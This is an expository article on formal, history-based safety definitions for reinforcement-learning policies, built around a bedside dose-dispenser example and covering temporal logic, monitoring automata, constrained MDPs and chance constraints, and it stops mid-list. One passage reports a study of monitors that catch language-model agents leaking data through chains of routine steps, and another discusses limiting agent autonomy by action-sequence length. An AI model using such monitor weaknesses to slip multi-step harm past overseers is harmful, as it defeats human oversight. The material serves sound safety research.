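# Formal definitions of safety for reinforcement learning policies judged over whole interaction histories

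## Histories, policies and environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and usually gets a numerical reward. Under the definitions of safety treated here, whether an agent is safe depends on everything it observed and did during a run, whereas some other definitions consider only how the run ends. Definitions based on the whole history suit requirements about timing, order and repetition, such as a minimum interval between two doses of a drug, because a violation may not be visible in the outcome. Their mathematical basis is general reinforcement learning, a theory that Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onward for agents in environments about which the designer assumes very little. The main question is which of these definitions a computer can check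 or a learner can meet, and under what assumptions.

### The agent and its environment

At each time step t, the environment produces an observation oₜ from a finite set, and the agent responds with an action aₜ from another finite set. The history is the sequence o₁a₁o₂a₂…, which is finite if the record stops at some step and infinite if the interaction continues forever. Some authors call it a transcript, trajectory or trace. Many let the agent move first, which changes little besides the notation. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) start with an observation, and so does the example below, because a medical device reads its sensor before it acts.

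A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any finite history. An environment e is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any finite history and action. Both may depend on the whole history. *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024) describes a service station where past long waits hurt the station's reputation and so affect how many customers arrive now.

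Dependence on the past can also come from ignorance. Van Roy considers coins of unknown bias, with every bias initially equally likely. After n tosses of a coin, k of them heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so an observer who has seen three heads in three tosses should assign probability 4/5 to a fourth. Earlier tosses do not affect the coin, but an environment that describes it from the observer's position depends on the full record of tosses.

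A policy is a function of the history, so it can describe an agent that learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a single function can behave one way on histories of fewer than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. An agent that starts out ignorant and improves therefore follows one fixed policy throughout. A claim that this policy is safe covers the agent's mistakes during training as well as its later behavior.

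A history contains only what passes between agent and environment. Van Roy compares a monochrome and a color camera in the same physical setting. Because their observations differ, the two cases are mathematically different environments. A harm that no sensor registers does not appear in the history, so a safety judgment based on histories will miss it unless the harm has other observable effects. The set-up also assumes that the agent and the environment influence each other only through actions and observations. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers this assumption accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine that is part of the world it acts on. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the separation between agent and environment and study agents that predict their own actions as well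 as their observations.

### A medicine dispenser

Medical treatment is a common application. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, gives the example of an agent that reads a patient's health indicators and decides whether to treat. A much simplified version will serve as the running example. A bedside dispenser observes "quiet", "alarm" or "collapse" at each step, and then chooses "give" or "wait". The hospital imposes two rules:

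- Rule A: after a dose at step t, the next dose comes no earlier than step t+3.
- Rule B: the dispenser answers an alarm at step t with a dose at step t or step t+1.

The final observation and the number of doses are not always enough to tell whether a run broke rule A. For example, two four-step runs may have "quiet" as every observation, including the one after the last action. If the actions are give-wait-wait-give in one run and give-give-wait-wait in the other, rule A allows the first, with doses at steps 1 and 4, but not the second, with doses at steps 1 and 2.

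No alarm sounds in either run, so rule B requires nothing. When alarms do sound, the two rules can conflict. If alarms sound at steps 1 and 2, the dispenser can keep both rules only by waiting at step 1 and giving a dose at step 2. If another alarm sounds at step 3, it cannot keep both, because rule B requires a dose at step 3 or 4, while rule A allows none between the dose at step 2 and step 5. Whether the dispenser can obey both rules therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy, so a claim of safety usually comes with an environment class, the set of environments in which the claim is to hold.

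### The probability of a history

Given a policy and an environment, the probability of a finite history is a product with two factors for each step, one from the environment and one from the policy:

P(o₁a₁…oₜaₜ) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂) · … · e(oₜ | o₁a₁…oₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | o₁a₁…oₜ)

Leike gives the same product with the actions first. For a worked case, let the dispenser's environment produce the next observation with these probabilities:

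| History so far | quiet | alarm | collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last two actions were both "give" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The last observation was "alarm" and the dispenser waited | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Anything else, including no history at all | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Let the policy be as follows. If the dispenser gave a dose at either of the two preceding steps, it waits. Otherwise it gives a dose with probability 0.9 on "alarm" or "collapse" and with probability 0.1 on "quiet". The history alarm, give, quiet, wait, alarm, wait then has probability

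0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0288.

Both factors of 1 come from the policy, which must wait at steps 2 and 3 after the dose at step 1. The alarm at step 3 has not yet been answered with a dose, and step 4 is the last step at which it can be. The third observation and action put the environment in the middle row of the table, so the dispenser gives a dose at step 4 with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.66, and breaks rule B with the remaining probability of 0.34. Runs that begin with this history and then break rule B at step 4 therefore have a total probability of 0.0288 × 0.34, or just under 0.01. The policy never breaks rule A, because it gives probability zero to every history in which two doses come too close together.

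### Events

The rules apply for as long as the dispenser runs, and the run may have no set end, so the definitions need probabilities over infinite histories. Because a single infinite history typically has probability zero, the theory works with sets of them. All the infinite histories that begin with a given finite history h form a cylinder set, which has probability P(h). The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* apply to decision processes, guarantees that exactly one probability measure over infinite histories agrees with these values.

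Cohen and colleagues define an event as a set of infinite histories; the event happens if the actual infinite history belongs to the set. They call a set of finite histories a context. "The dispenser has just given two doses in a row" is a context, and "the dispenser breaks rule A at some step" is an event. Any context yields an event, namely that the context occurs at some point, but not every event can be obtained this way. For example, no finite history can establish that the dispenser never breaks rule A. A finite history that contains a breach does establish that the rule has been broken, and is called a bad prefix. Leike notes that, under the axiom of choice, some sets of infinite histories are too irregular to have a probability. Rules like the dispenser's do not produce such sets.

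An event that may be avoided in a run of any finite length can still have probability 1 over an infinite run. Under the policy and environment above, whatever has happened so far, the next observation is an alarm with probability at least 0.2. The dispenser then waits with probability at least 0.1, and a collapse follows with probability 0.1. Every two steps therefore carry a chance of collapse of at least 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a collapse is at most 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. This chance is positive for every finite number of steps but zero over an infinite run, so a safety claim for this dispenser would mean little without specifying the length of the run.

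### Reward, value and regret

A reward is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the agent receives at each step and that measures how well it is doing. If the dispenser earned 1 for each "quiet" and 0 otherwise, give-wait-wait-give and give-give-wait-wait would earn the same total reward in the two runs above.

The value of a policy after a history is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. For a discount factor γ below 1,

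V(h) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h],

where E stands for the expected value and t is the step that follows h. Meulemans and colleagues include the factor 1 − γ so that the value, like each reward, lies between 0 and 1.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a reference policy over the whole run. Leike uses the best policy for the true environment as the reference and subtracts the agent's expected total reward over m steps from that policy's, without discounting. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how much better a modified version of the agent's own policy would have done from each situation the agent actually reached. After an irreversible mistake, Leike's regret can keep growing because the reference policy never made the mistake. In Bowling and Elelimy's measure, every later comparison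 starts from the damaged situation, where there may be no policy that does well, and the one bad decision has little effect on a long average. Their measure is therefore useful for judging whether an agent adapts to its circumstances, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent avoided disaster.

### When the present state suffices

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a narrower model. In Leike's definition, an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and the action that follows it. The observation is then called the state. The dispenser's environment is not an MDP, because after "quiet" and "give", a collapse has probability 0.5 if the action before that was also "give", and probability 0 if it was "wait".

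*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), an empirical study of training environments, notes that many modern environments violate the Markov assumption, particularly those that involve language, memory or tool use. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a terminal. The agent sees pixels and sends keystrokes, and the environment behind the screen is far more complex than the agent.

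A designer can often restore the Markov property with a richer state. Van Roy describes a state as a running summary that the agent updates after every action and observation. The summary yields an MDP if the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. For the dispenser, the summary need only record the latest observation, the last two actions, and whether an alarm from the previous step still needs a dose. This record is also enough to check rules A and B at each step. But a summary that is sufficient for one purpose may omit information needed for another. Van Roy's service station can use the queue length to choose between fast and slow service, but the queue length does not show whether any customer has waited for an hour.

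The history can always serve as the state, because it contains the whole interaction so far. This makes every environment an MDP, but one in which no state occurs twice. Leike observes that algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting each state many times. Bowling and Elelimy argue that states do not repeat this way in the real world, giving the example that their reader can never return to the state before reading their words.

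In a finite MDP, some memoryless policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state, achieves at least as much expected reward as any other policy. The proof in RL Theory uses the occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times each state-action pair occurs, with later occurrences discounted. Expected reward depends on the policy only through this measure, and for every policy and starting state there is a memoryless policy with the same measure. The calculation does not use the spacing of the actions, which is the subject of rule A.

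A ward where every observation is "quiet" can be modelled as an MDP with a single state. One dispenser gives a dose at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and never breaks rule A. Another has no memory and gives a dose at each step with probability 1/(1 + γ + γ²), which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.9. Both have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same expected discounted reward if the reward depends only on the current observation and action. But after any dose, the memoryless dispenser gives another within two steps with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 0.60, and in an unending run it breaks rule A with probability one. Adding the last two actions to the state solves the problem, provided the designer already knows rule A when choosing the state.

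## Which histories count as unsafe

A safety claim requires a verdict, a function that labels each history safe or unsafe. The simplest verdicts depend only on how the run ends or on each step taken separately, and neither can express a rule like the dispenser's rule A. A verdict on the whole history can express any such rule. However, for some rules no finite record can show a violation, and checking others takes unlimited memory.

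### Outcomes, steps and histories

*Soteria* (2026) combines all three kinds of verdict for software agents in which a language model chooses what tools to call. For an agent that handles reservations, an outcome condition might require that the reservation is cancelled and the refund is correct. Each tool has a precondition that the arguments of a single call must satisfy. A rule on the whole run can require the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. An agent that guessed the right reservation number could meet the outcome condition and every precondition but still break this rule.

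An outcome verdict for the dispenser might label a run unsafe if the last observation is "collapse". It would pass a run in which the patient collapsed at step 3 and recovered by step 6. It would also treat give-wait-wait-give and give-give-wait-wait alike if every observation is "quiet". *AgentLTL* (2026) gives a similar example from software, in which two runs of an agent that answers questions about code began with the same prompt and ended with the same answer but took different steps. A check of the answer counts both as correct.

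A step verdict applies to each pair of state and action. In the usual version, a constrained MDP, every pair has a cost c(s, a), and the policy must keep the expected discounted sum of costs below a threshold. If the state is the latest observation, such a cost can discourage doses on "quiet", but it cannot enforce rule A. Suppose every observation is "quiet", γ = 0.9, and a dose has a higher cost than waiting. The total cost then rises with the discounted number of doses. This number is 1 + 0.729 = 1.729 for give-wait-wait-give, which obeys rule A, but only 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539 for wait-wait-give-give, which breaks it. Any threshold that allows the first run therefore allows the second. If a dose instead has a lower cost than waiting, give-give-wait-wait, which also breaks rule A, has a lower total than give-wait-wait-give.

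*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied this weakness in language-model agents. An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to an outsider. Each step is routine, but together they leak data. The study collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and tested several monitors on 72 of those runs. A second language model that judged one step at a time detected 52.6% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. A monitor that kept a running record of the data and tools the agent had used detected 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%. The comparison favors this monitor because the study defined a violation in terms of the same running record.

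### Long sequences of harmless actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, applies this reasoning to catastrophic risks. Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can exclude any that would be disastrous on its own. The remaining actions, such as writing a document or searching the web, are harmless under normal conditions, and combining a few of them is probably not much worse. But nobody can be sure that the same holds for thousands or millions of actions optimized toward a goal, because such a sequence could gradually change the environment until an ordinary action is no longer safe.

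In principle, a designer could handle this with a step verdict that lists the dangerous states. Osogami objects that in an open-ended environment nobody can define the relevant state, let alone observe it, whereas an agent's own actions are easy to record. Osogami therefore proposes judging only the sequence of actions and requiring that it be acceptable from any normal starting state. In the simplest version, an agent may take T steps without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. This assumes that sequences of T − 1 steps leave the world in a safe condition and that no single action taken from such a condition is catastrophic. Osogami says that only experience can support these assumptions.

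The evidence would be hard to collect because even two actions allow more than a million sequences of 20 steps, so tests can cover only a small sample of longer ones. Length is also a crude measure of danger, since the dispenser can break rule A in two steps or obey it for a thousand. Osogami accepts that a longer sequence is not always more dangerous, and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. Leaving out the observations also loses information. The actions alone determine whether a run obeys rule A, but two consecutive waits break rule B only if an alarm sounded at the first wait.

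### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to prove programs correct, because a program that runs indefinitely has no final result to check. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for two kinds of requirement on such programs. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

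The formal definitions treat a property P as the set of infinite histories that satisfy a requirement. A finite history is a bad prefix for P if none of its infinite continuations belongs to P.

- P is a safety property if every infinite history outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so that every finite history has a continuation in P.

Rule A is a safety property because any history that breaks it contains two doses too close together, and everything up to the later dose is a bad prefix. Rule B is also a safety property, even though it requires the dispenser to do something. If an alarm sounds at step t and the dispenser waits at steps t and t+1, no later dose can undo the violation. Rule B would still be a safety property if its deadline were a million steps.

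Without a deadline, rule B becomes "every alarm eventually gets a dose", which is a liveness property. However long an alarm has gone unanswered, the dispenser might still give a dose at the next step, so no finite record can prove a breach. This makes the requirement very weak in practice. The example policy above always has some chance of giving a dose within the next few steps, so it eventually answers every alarm with probability 1, even though it sometimes misses rule B's original deadline.

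A violation can become certain before it occurs. Suppose the dispenser gives a dose at step 1 and waits when an alarm sounds at step 2. Rule B now requires a dose at step 3, while rule A allows none before step 4. The dispenser has not broken either rule, but the history is already a bad prefix for the two rules together. A violation that is only likely does not make a history a bad prefix. If a collapse will follow with probability 0.99, the history still has a continuation that satisfies "no collapse ever occurs".

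Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For any property P, let S be the set of infinite histories that have no bad prefix for P. Let L contain every history in P and every history outside S. A history belongs to both S and L exactly when it belongs to P. It remains to check that the two sets are of the right kind:

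- S is a safety property. A history outside S begins with a bad prefix for P, and all continuations of that prefix are outside S too.
- L is a liveness property. If a finite history is not a bad prefix for P, it has a continuation in P. If it is one, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

The requirement "the dispenser gives exactly one dose" combines a safety property, "at most one dose", with a liveness property, "at least one dose". A monitor can detect a breach of the safety property as soon as the dispenser gives a second dose, but it cannot establish a breach of the liveness property while the run continues.

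### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for requirements on infinite histories. Its formulas combine propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "alarm" and "give", with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use four temporal operators:

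- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before then.

In this notation, rule A is G(give → ¬X give ∧ ¬XX give), and rule B is G(alarm → give ∨ X give). The rule "no dose until an alarm sounds" can be written as G ¬give ∨ (¬give U alarm). It is easy to write just ¬give U alarm, but that formula also requires an alarm to sound at some point, so a history with no alarms would violate it.

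LTL formulas fall into classes according to what a finite history can prove about them. Yang and colleagues describe seven classes, four of which appear here:

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Can a finite history prove a breach? | Can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dose at steps 1 and 2 | ¬give ∧ X ¬give | finitary | yes | yes |
| Rule A | G(give → ¬X give ∧ ¬XX give) | safety | yes | no |
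| At least one dose | F give | guarantee | no | yes |
| Every alarm eventually gets a dose | G(alarm → F give) | recurrence | no | no |

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether a history satisfies it. The finitary formulas are exactly those that belong to both the safety class and the guarantee class. Rule A is not finitary, because a breach could come at any time, but it becomes finitary if it applies only to the first 1,000 steps. Such formulas can be very long, since plain LTL requires writing out each step. Yang and colleagues prove that finitary formulas are the only ones for which an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in every unknown environment with a standard statistical guarantee.

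### A memory for rule A

To check rule A, a monitor does not need the whole history. It needs to know only how many more steps the dispenser must wait. A finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them, can store this. It starts in "ready" and moves after each action:

| Current state | If the dispenser waits | If it gives a dose |
|---|---|---|
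| ready | ready | two waits left |
| two waits left | one wait left | violated |
| one wait left | ready | violated |
| violated | violated | violated |

On give-wait-wait-give, the automaton goes from "ready" to "two waits left", then to "one wait left", back to "ready", and then to "two waits left" again. It never reaches "violated", so the run obeys rule A. On give-give-wait-wait, it goes from "ready" to "two waits left" and then to "violated", where it stays.

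*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calls a safety property regular if a finite automaton can recognize exactly its bad prefixes. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, but some regular ones have no LTL formula. One example is "no dose at an even-numbered step", which an automaton can check by tracking whether the step number is odd or even.

Goodall and Belardinelli then combine the environment's state s and the automaton's state q into a single state (s, q). After each step, the environment moves as usual and the automaton updates its memory. A run breaks the property exactly when it reaches a combined state in which q is "violated". Therefore,

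P(the property holds) = 1 − P(the run ever reaches a violated state).

This turns a constraint on histories into a constraint on states, so the methods for computing safe actions in an MDP apply. In the quiet ward, for example, a dispenser that observes the automaton's state can satisfy rule A with certainty by giving a dose in "ready" and waiting otherwise. Its policy is still memoryless in the technical sense, because the memory is now part of the state.

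### How much memory a rule needs

Combining an environment of n states with an automaton of m states gives up to n × m states. A minimum interval of k steps between doses requires k + 1 automaton states, so the automaton for a rule like rule A grows linearly with k. Each additional rule multiplies the number of states, although many combinations may be redundant. Rule B needs three states, for "nothing due", "dose due now" and "violated". With the four for rule A, this gives 12 combinations, but only five are necessary. All the combinations in which the dispenser has broken a rule can merge into one, along with the combination of "one wait left" and "dose due now", from which a breach is certain. "Two waits left" never occurs together with "dose due now", because the dispenser has just given a dose.

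Rules about frequency need more memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) includes some experiments in which a simulated agent could spend at most 15% of the past 20 steps, or three steps, outside a safe zone. A simple automaton would store which of the last 19 steps were outside. At most three of them can be outside, so there are 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1,160 possibilities, plus the violated state. A smaller automaton can merge some of these. Another rule in the paper limits a robot's average speed over the past 50 steps. Speed is continuous, so no finite automaton can check that rule exactly.

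No finite automaton can check certain rules, even when there are only a few possible observations and actions. One such rule is that the total number of doses must never exceed the total number of alarms so far. After five unanswered alarms, the dispenser may give five doses, and after six it may give six. The monitor must therefore distinguish every possible number of unanswered alarms, which takes infinitely many states. The rule is still a safety property, since the first excess dose completes a bad prefix. A counter can check it, and if the run has a known maximum length, the counter needs only finitely many values.

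Other verdicts cannot be computed at all. There are only countably many formulas and computer programs but uncountably many sets of infinite histories, so most of these sets have no exact description.

In practice, designers often choose a memory that is small but imperfect. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records five levels of data sensitivity, four of tool power and three of reversibility, which makes 60 states. They group these states into five risk levels and predict how the level will change. Using the previous risk level as well as the current one raised prediction accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%, so the current level alone leaves out relevant information. The share of violations detected did not change.

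### Learning the rule from examples

The discussion so far assumes that the designer knows the rule. Often people can recognize an unsafe run but cannot write down a general criterion, and a growing body of research tries to infer one from examples. Many of these methods still assume that each step can be judged on its own. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for instance, learns a cost for each pair of state and action. If the state omits the relevant past, such a method cannot learn rule A, however much data it has.

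Low and Kumar instead learn from whole runs and parts of runs that carry the label "safe" or "unsafe". A recurrent neural network reads a run one step at a time and keeps a numerical summary hₜ of what came before. At each step, it estimates the probability that the step is safe given the state, the summary and the action, and the product of these estimates is the predicted probability that the whole run is safe:

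P(safe) = P(step 0 is safe | s₀, h₀, a₀) × … × P(step T is safe | s_T, h_T, a_T).

The agent's policy also receives hₜ, which plays the same role as the automaton's state. The network, trained on about 400,000 runs per task, classified 97–99% of runs correctly. In the main experiments, with simulated robots and vehicles, the agent learned policies that met the target of obeying the hidden rule in 90% of runs. A version without access to hₜ did worse on three of the tasks but reasonably well on most. The authors suggest that the current state often carries indirect information about the past. The labels came from a script that already contained the rule, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human judgments.

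Low and Kumar's definition of a safe run also excludes some rules, because it requires every part of a safe run to be safe when judged separately. Rule A meets this requirement, since removing the beginning of a lawful run cannot bring two doses too close together, but rules about what must come first do not. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of requiring authentication before access to data. A run in which the agent logs in and then reads the data is safe, but the second half alone looks exactly like a breach unless the state records the login.

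Other methods produce an explicit rule that people can read. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines safety rules for language-model agents using runs labeled safe or unsafe. *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal-logic constraints from demonstrations of acceptable behavior. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns an automaton for a task from raw experience such as images, so a designer doesn't have to define propositions like "alarm" first.

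In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which histories to ask about. Their method uses a version of LTL for finite histories, in which "eventually" means before the history ends. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far and takes one as its hypothesis. It then looks for a history on which the hypothesis and a rival formula disagree, and asks a teacher to label it. Either label rules out one of the two formulas. If no such history exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the method discards the rival without asking the teacher.

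In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. To distinguish this rule from a similar formula that allows a second pickup before the delivery, the method asks the teacher to label the history pickup, pickup, deliver. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates the similar formula. The method found the correct rule after 16 labels when the teacher also gave a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without it.

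Roy and Huang prove that their method always finds a formula equivalent to the correct one if the search includes the correct formula and the method compares every rival. In tests on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, it needed fewer than seven labels on average beyond the first ten. These tests used a simulated teacher. The proof assumes that every label is correct, and a single wrong label can eliminate the correct formula.

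When the search may have missed the correct formula, testing the final one on new random histories gives a weaker guarantee. If a formula mislabels more than 5% of histories, the probability that it labels all 59 new ones correctly is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. But this error rate applies only to the distribution from which the test histories come. If a particular kind of disaster almost never appears in that distribution, a formula that labels every such disaster safe will usually pass.

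## When a policy counts as safe, in one environment and in a class of them

A verdict applies to a single history, but a policy can produce many histories, and the environment influences which one occurs. To call a policy safe, a designer must decide how probable unsafe histories may be. A designer who does not know the true environment must also decide in which environments the claim should hold. Under some combinations of these choices, no policy is safe.

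### Four criteria for one environment

Let U be the set of histories that the verdict labels unsafe. The risk R(π, e) is the probability that policy π, running in environment e, produces a history in U. Call a history possible if all its finite beginnings have positive probability. Four criteria are common:

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sure safety | no possible history belongs to U |
| Almost-sure safety | R(π, e) = 0 |
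| Chance constraint | R(π, e) ≤ δ |
| Expected-cost constraint | E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d |

Here δ is the tolerated risk, cₜ ≥ 0 is the cost at step t, γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor, and d is the cost limit.

For a safety property, sure and almost-sure safety are equivalent. Any unsafe history begins with a bad prefix, and if the history is possible, that prefix has positive probability, so the risk is positive. The two criteria can differ when a violation can't be established from any finite history, as with the requirement that every alarm is eventually followed by a dose. The example policy from the first section meets this requirement with probability 1 but could wait forever after an alarm, so it is almost surely but not surely safe.

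Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, write the chance constraint as E[s₀ × s₁ × … × s_N] ≥ 1 − δ, where sₖ is 1 if the state at step k is safe and 0 otherwise. The product is zero whether one state is unsafe or many are. An expected-cost constraint instead sums the costs over all steps, so each violation adds to the total.

A constrained MDP uses the expected-cost constraint, as in the previous section. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, describe this as the common formulation of safe reinforcement learning. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and attribute the popularity of this one to its mathematical form. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so if both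 use the same discount factor, reward minus λ times cost can be treated as a single reward. An algorithm that maximizes reward can then handle the constraint by adjusting the weight λ.

### The number of violations and the chance of any

Suppose each violation has a cost of 1, without discounting. Policy A produces ten violations in 1% of its histories and none in the rest. Policy B produces one violation in 10% of its histories and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the probability of any violation is 1% for A and 10% for B. A constrained MDP with this cost therefore accepts both or rejects both, whereas a chance constraint with δ = 5% accepts only A.

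An expected-cost limit can still guarantee a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of any violation is at most the expected number of violations, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 keeps the risk at or below 5%. However, this limit also rejects the ten-violation policy, whose risk is only 1%.

With discounting, even this guarantee fails. If γ = 0.99, a violation after 500 steps adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the discounted cost. A policy that is certain to commit one violation at that point would therefore satisfy a cost limit of 0.01.

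The amount of damage can also vary greatly from run to run. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can at each step go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn an expected reward of 5, but the random one exceeds 5 units of damage in 33% of its runs (a probability of (5/6)⁶) and exceeds 10 units in 13%.

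Limiting the damage in nearly every run requires a different constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the total depends on the whole run, the paper lets the policy use more than the current state. In the left-right example, the damage so far is enough additional information. Wachi and colleagues describe a general method that turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step by adding the remaining cost budget to the state.

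Adding memory to the state can also turn a chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint. If the state records whether a violation has already occurred, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones. Without discounting, the expected cost equals the risk. Hao and colleagues propose a similar measure of danger, which in its simplest form is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the time of the first violation. Under this measure, the ten-violation policy scores at most 0.01 and the one-violation policy at most 0.10. The problem with the usual constrained MDP therefore comes from what its cost counts, and a suitable cost on a richer state can avoid it.

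### How risk compounds

If each step is safe with probability 0.999, given that all earlier steps were safe, the probability of 1,000 safe steps in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires a risk per step of about 1 in 100,000, and even then the probability of staying safe falls to about 37% after 100,000 steps.

As with the collapses in the first section, any constant risk per step makes an eventual violation certain in an endless run. A risk that shrinks over time can still make one certain. If the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of no violation in T steps is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², that chance stays above one half for every T. In general, the agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the sum of the risks over all steps is finite.

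The 37% figure depends on measuring the risk at each step only among runs with no earlier violation. A designer might know only that, across all runs of 1,000 steps, 0.1% are in violation at each step. The risk over a whole run could then vary widely. If the same 0.1% of runs are in violation throughout, the other 99.9% are safe, but if every run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, no run is safe.

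*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) nevertheless uses the average safety per step in place of the safety of the whole run, because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can maximize an average. The paper notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for a safe run, so it requires a higher average to compensate. By the inequality above, an average of 99.999% over 1,000 steps means at most 0.01 expected violations, and so at most a 1% risk of any violation during the run. This bound on the run's risk equals the average risk per step only when that risk is zero.

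### The case against a positive cost limit

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit is wrong when a violation means catastrophe. Such a limit suits costs that a designer can accept in moderation, such as machine wear or battery use. But they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure, such as a robot colliding with people working nearby. They note that most earlier work used positive limits, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In their view, using such a limit confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm and makes training sensitive to the value chosen.

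Wagner and colleagues propose a limit of zero on expected cost. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the probability of any violation is zero. The policies that satisfy the constraint are then exactly the almost surely safe ones, and neither the number of violations nor discounting matters. Wagner and colleagues apply this limit to the final policy and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm.

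A chance constraint with positive δ has a related weakness, because the optimal policy may fail as often as δ allows in order to reduce cost. Schmid and colleagues give an example with a single choice between an action that costs 0 and is always unsafe, and one that costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks each action with equal probability. In half of its runs, it therefore takes the action that is certain to be unsafe. They propose counting only the cost of safe runs, since the battery a drone saves doesn't matter if it crashes. Failing then no longer lowers the cost, so always taking the second action, which is safe 50% of the time, becomes an optimal policy too.

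A limit of zero is of little use if no policy can meet it. In the environment from the first section, no dispenser can rule out a collapse. An alarm sounds at step 1 with probability 0.2. If the dispenser waits, a collapse follows with probability 0.1. If it gives a dose, a second alarm sounds with probability 0.2. A second dose then leads to a collapse with probability 0.5, and waiting leads to one with probability 0.1. Every policy therefore has a risk of at least 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 within three steps.

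In such a case, minimizing expected cost is still a sensible goal, and Wagner and colleagues prove that the expected cost of their idealized algorithm converges to the lowest attainable level in a finite MDP. But when that level is above zero, the policy with the lowest expected cost may not have the lowest risk, for the reasons given above. A hospital that uses the dispenser anyway accepts some risk, which it would do better to state as the probability of any collapse over a run of known length.

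### Safety when the environment is uncertain

So far the environment e has been fixed. If a designer knows only that it belongs to some class M, a claim that a policy is safe can take at least three forms:

- In every member: R(π, e) ≤ δ for every e in M.
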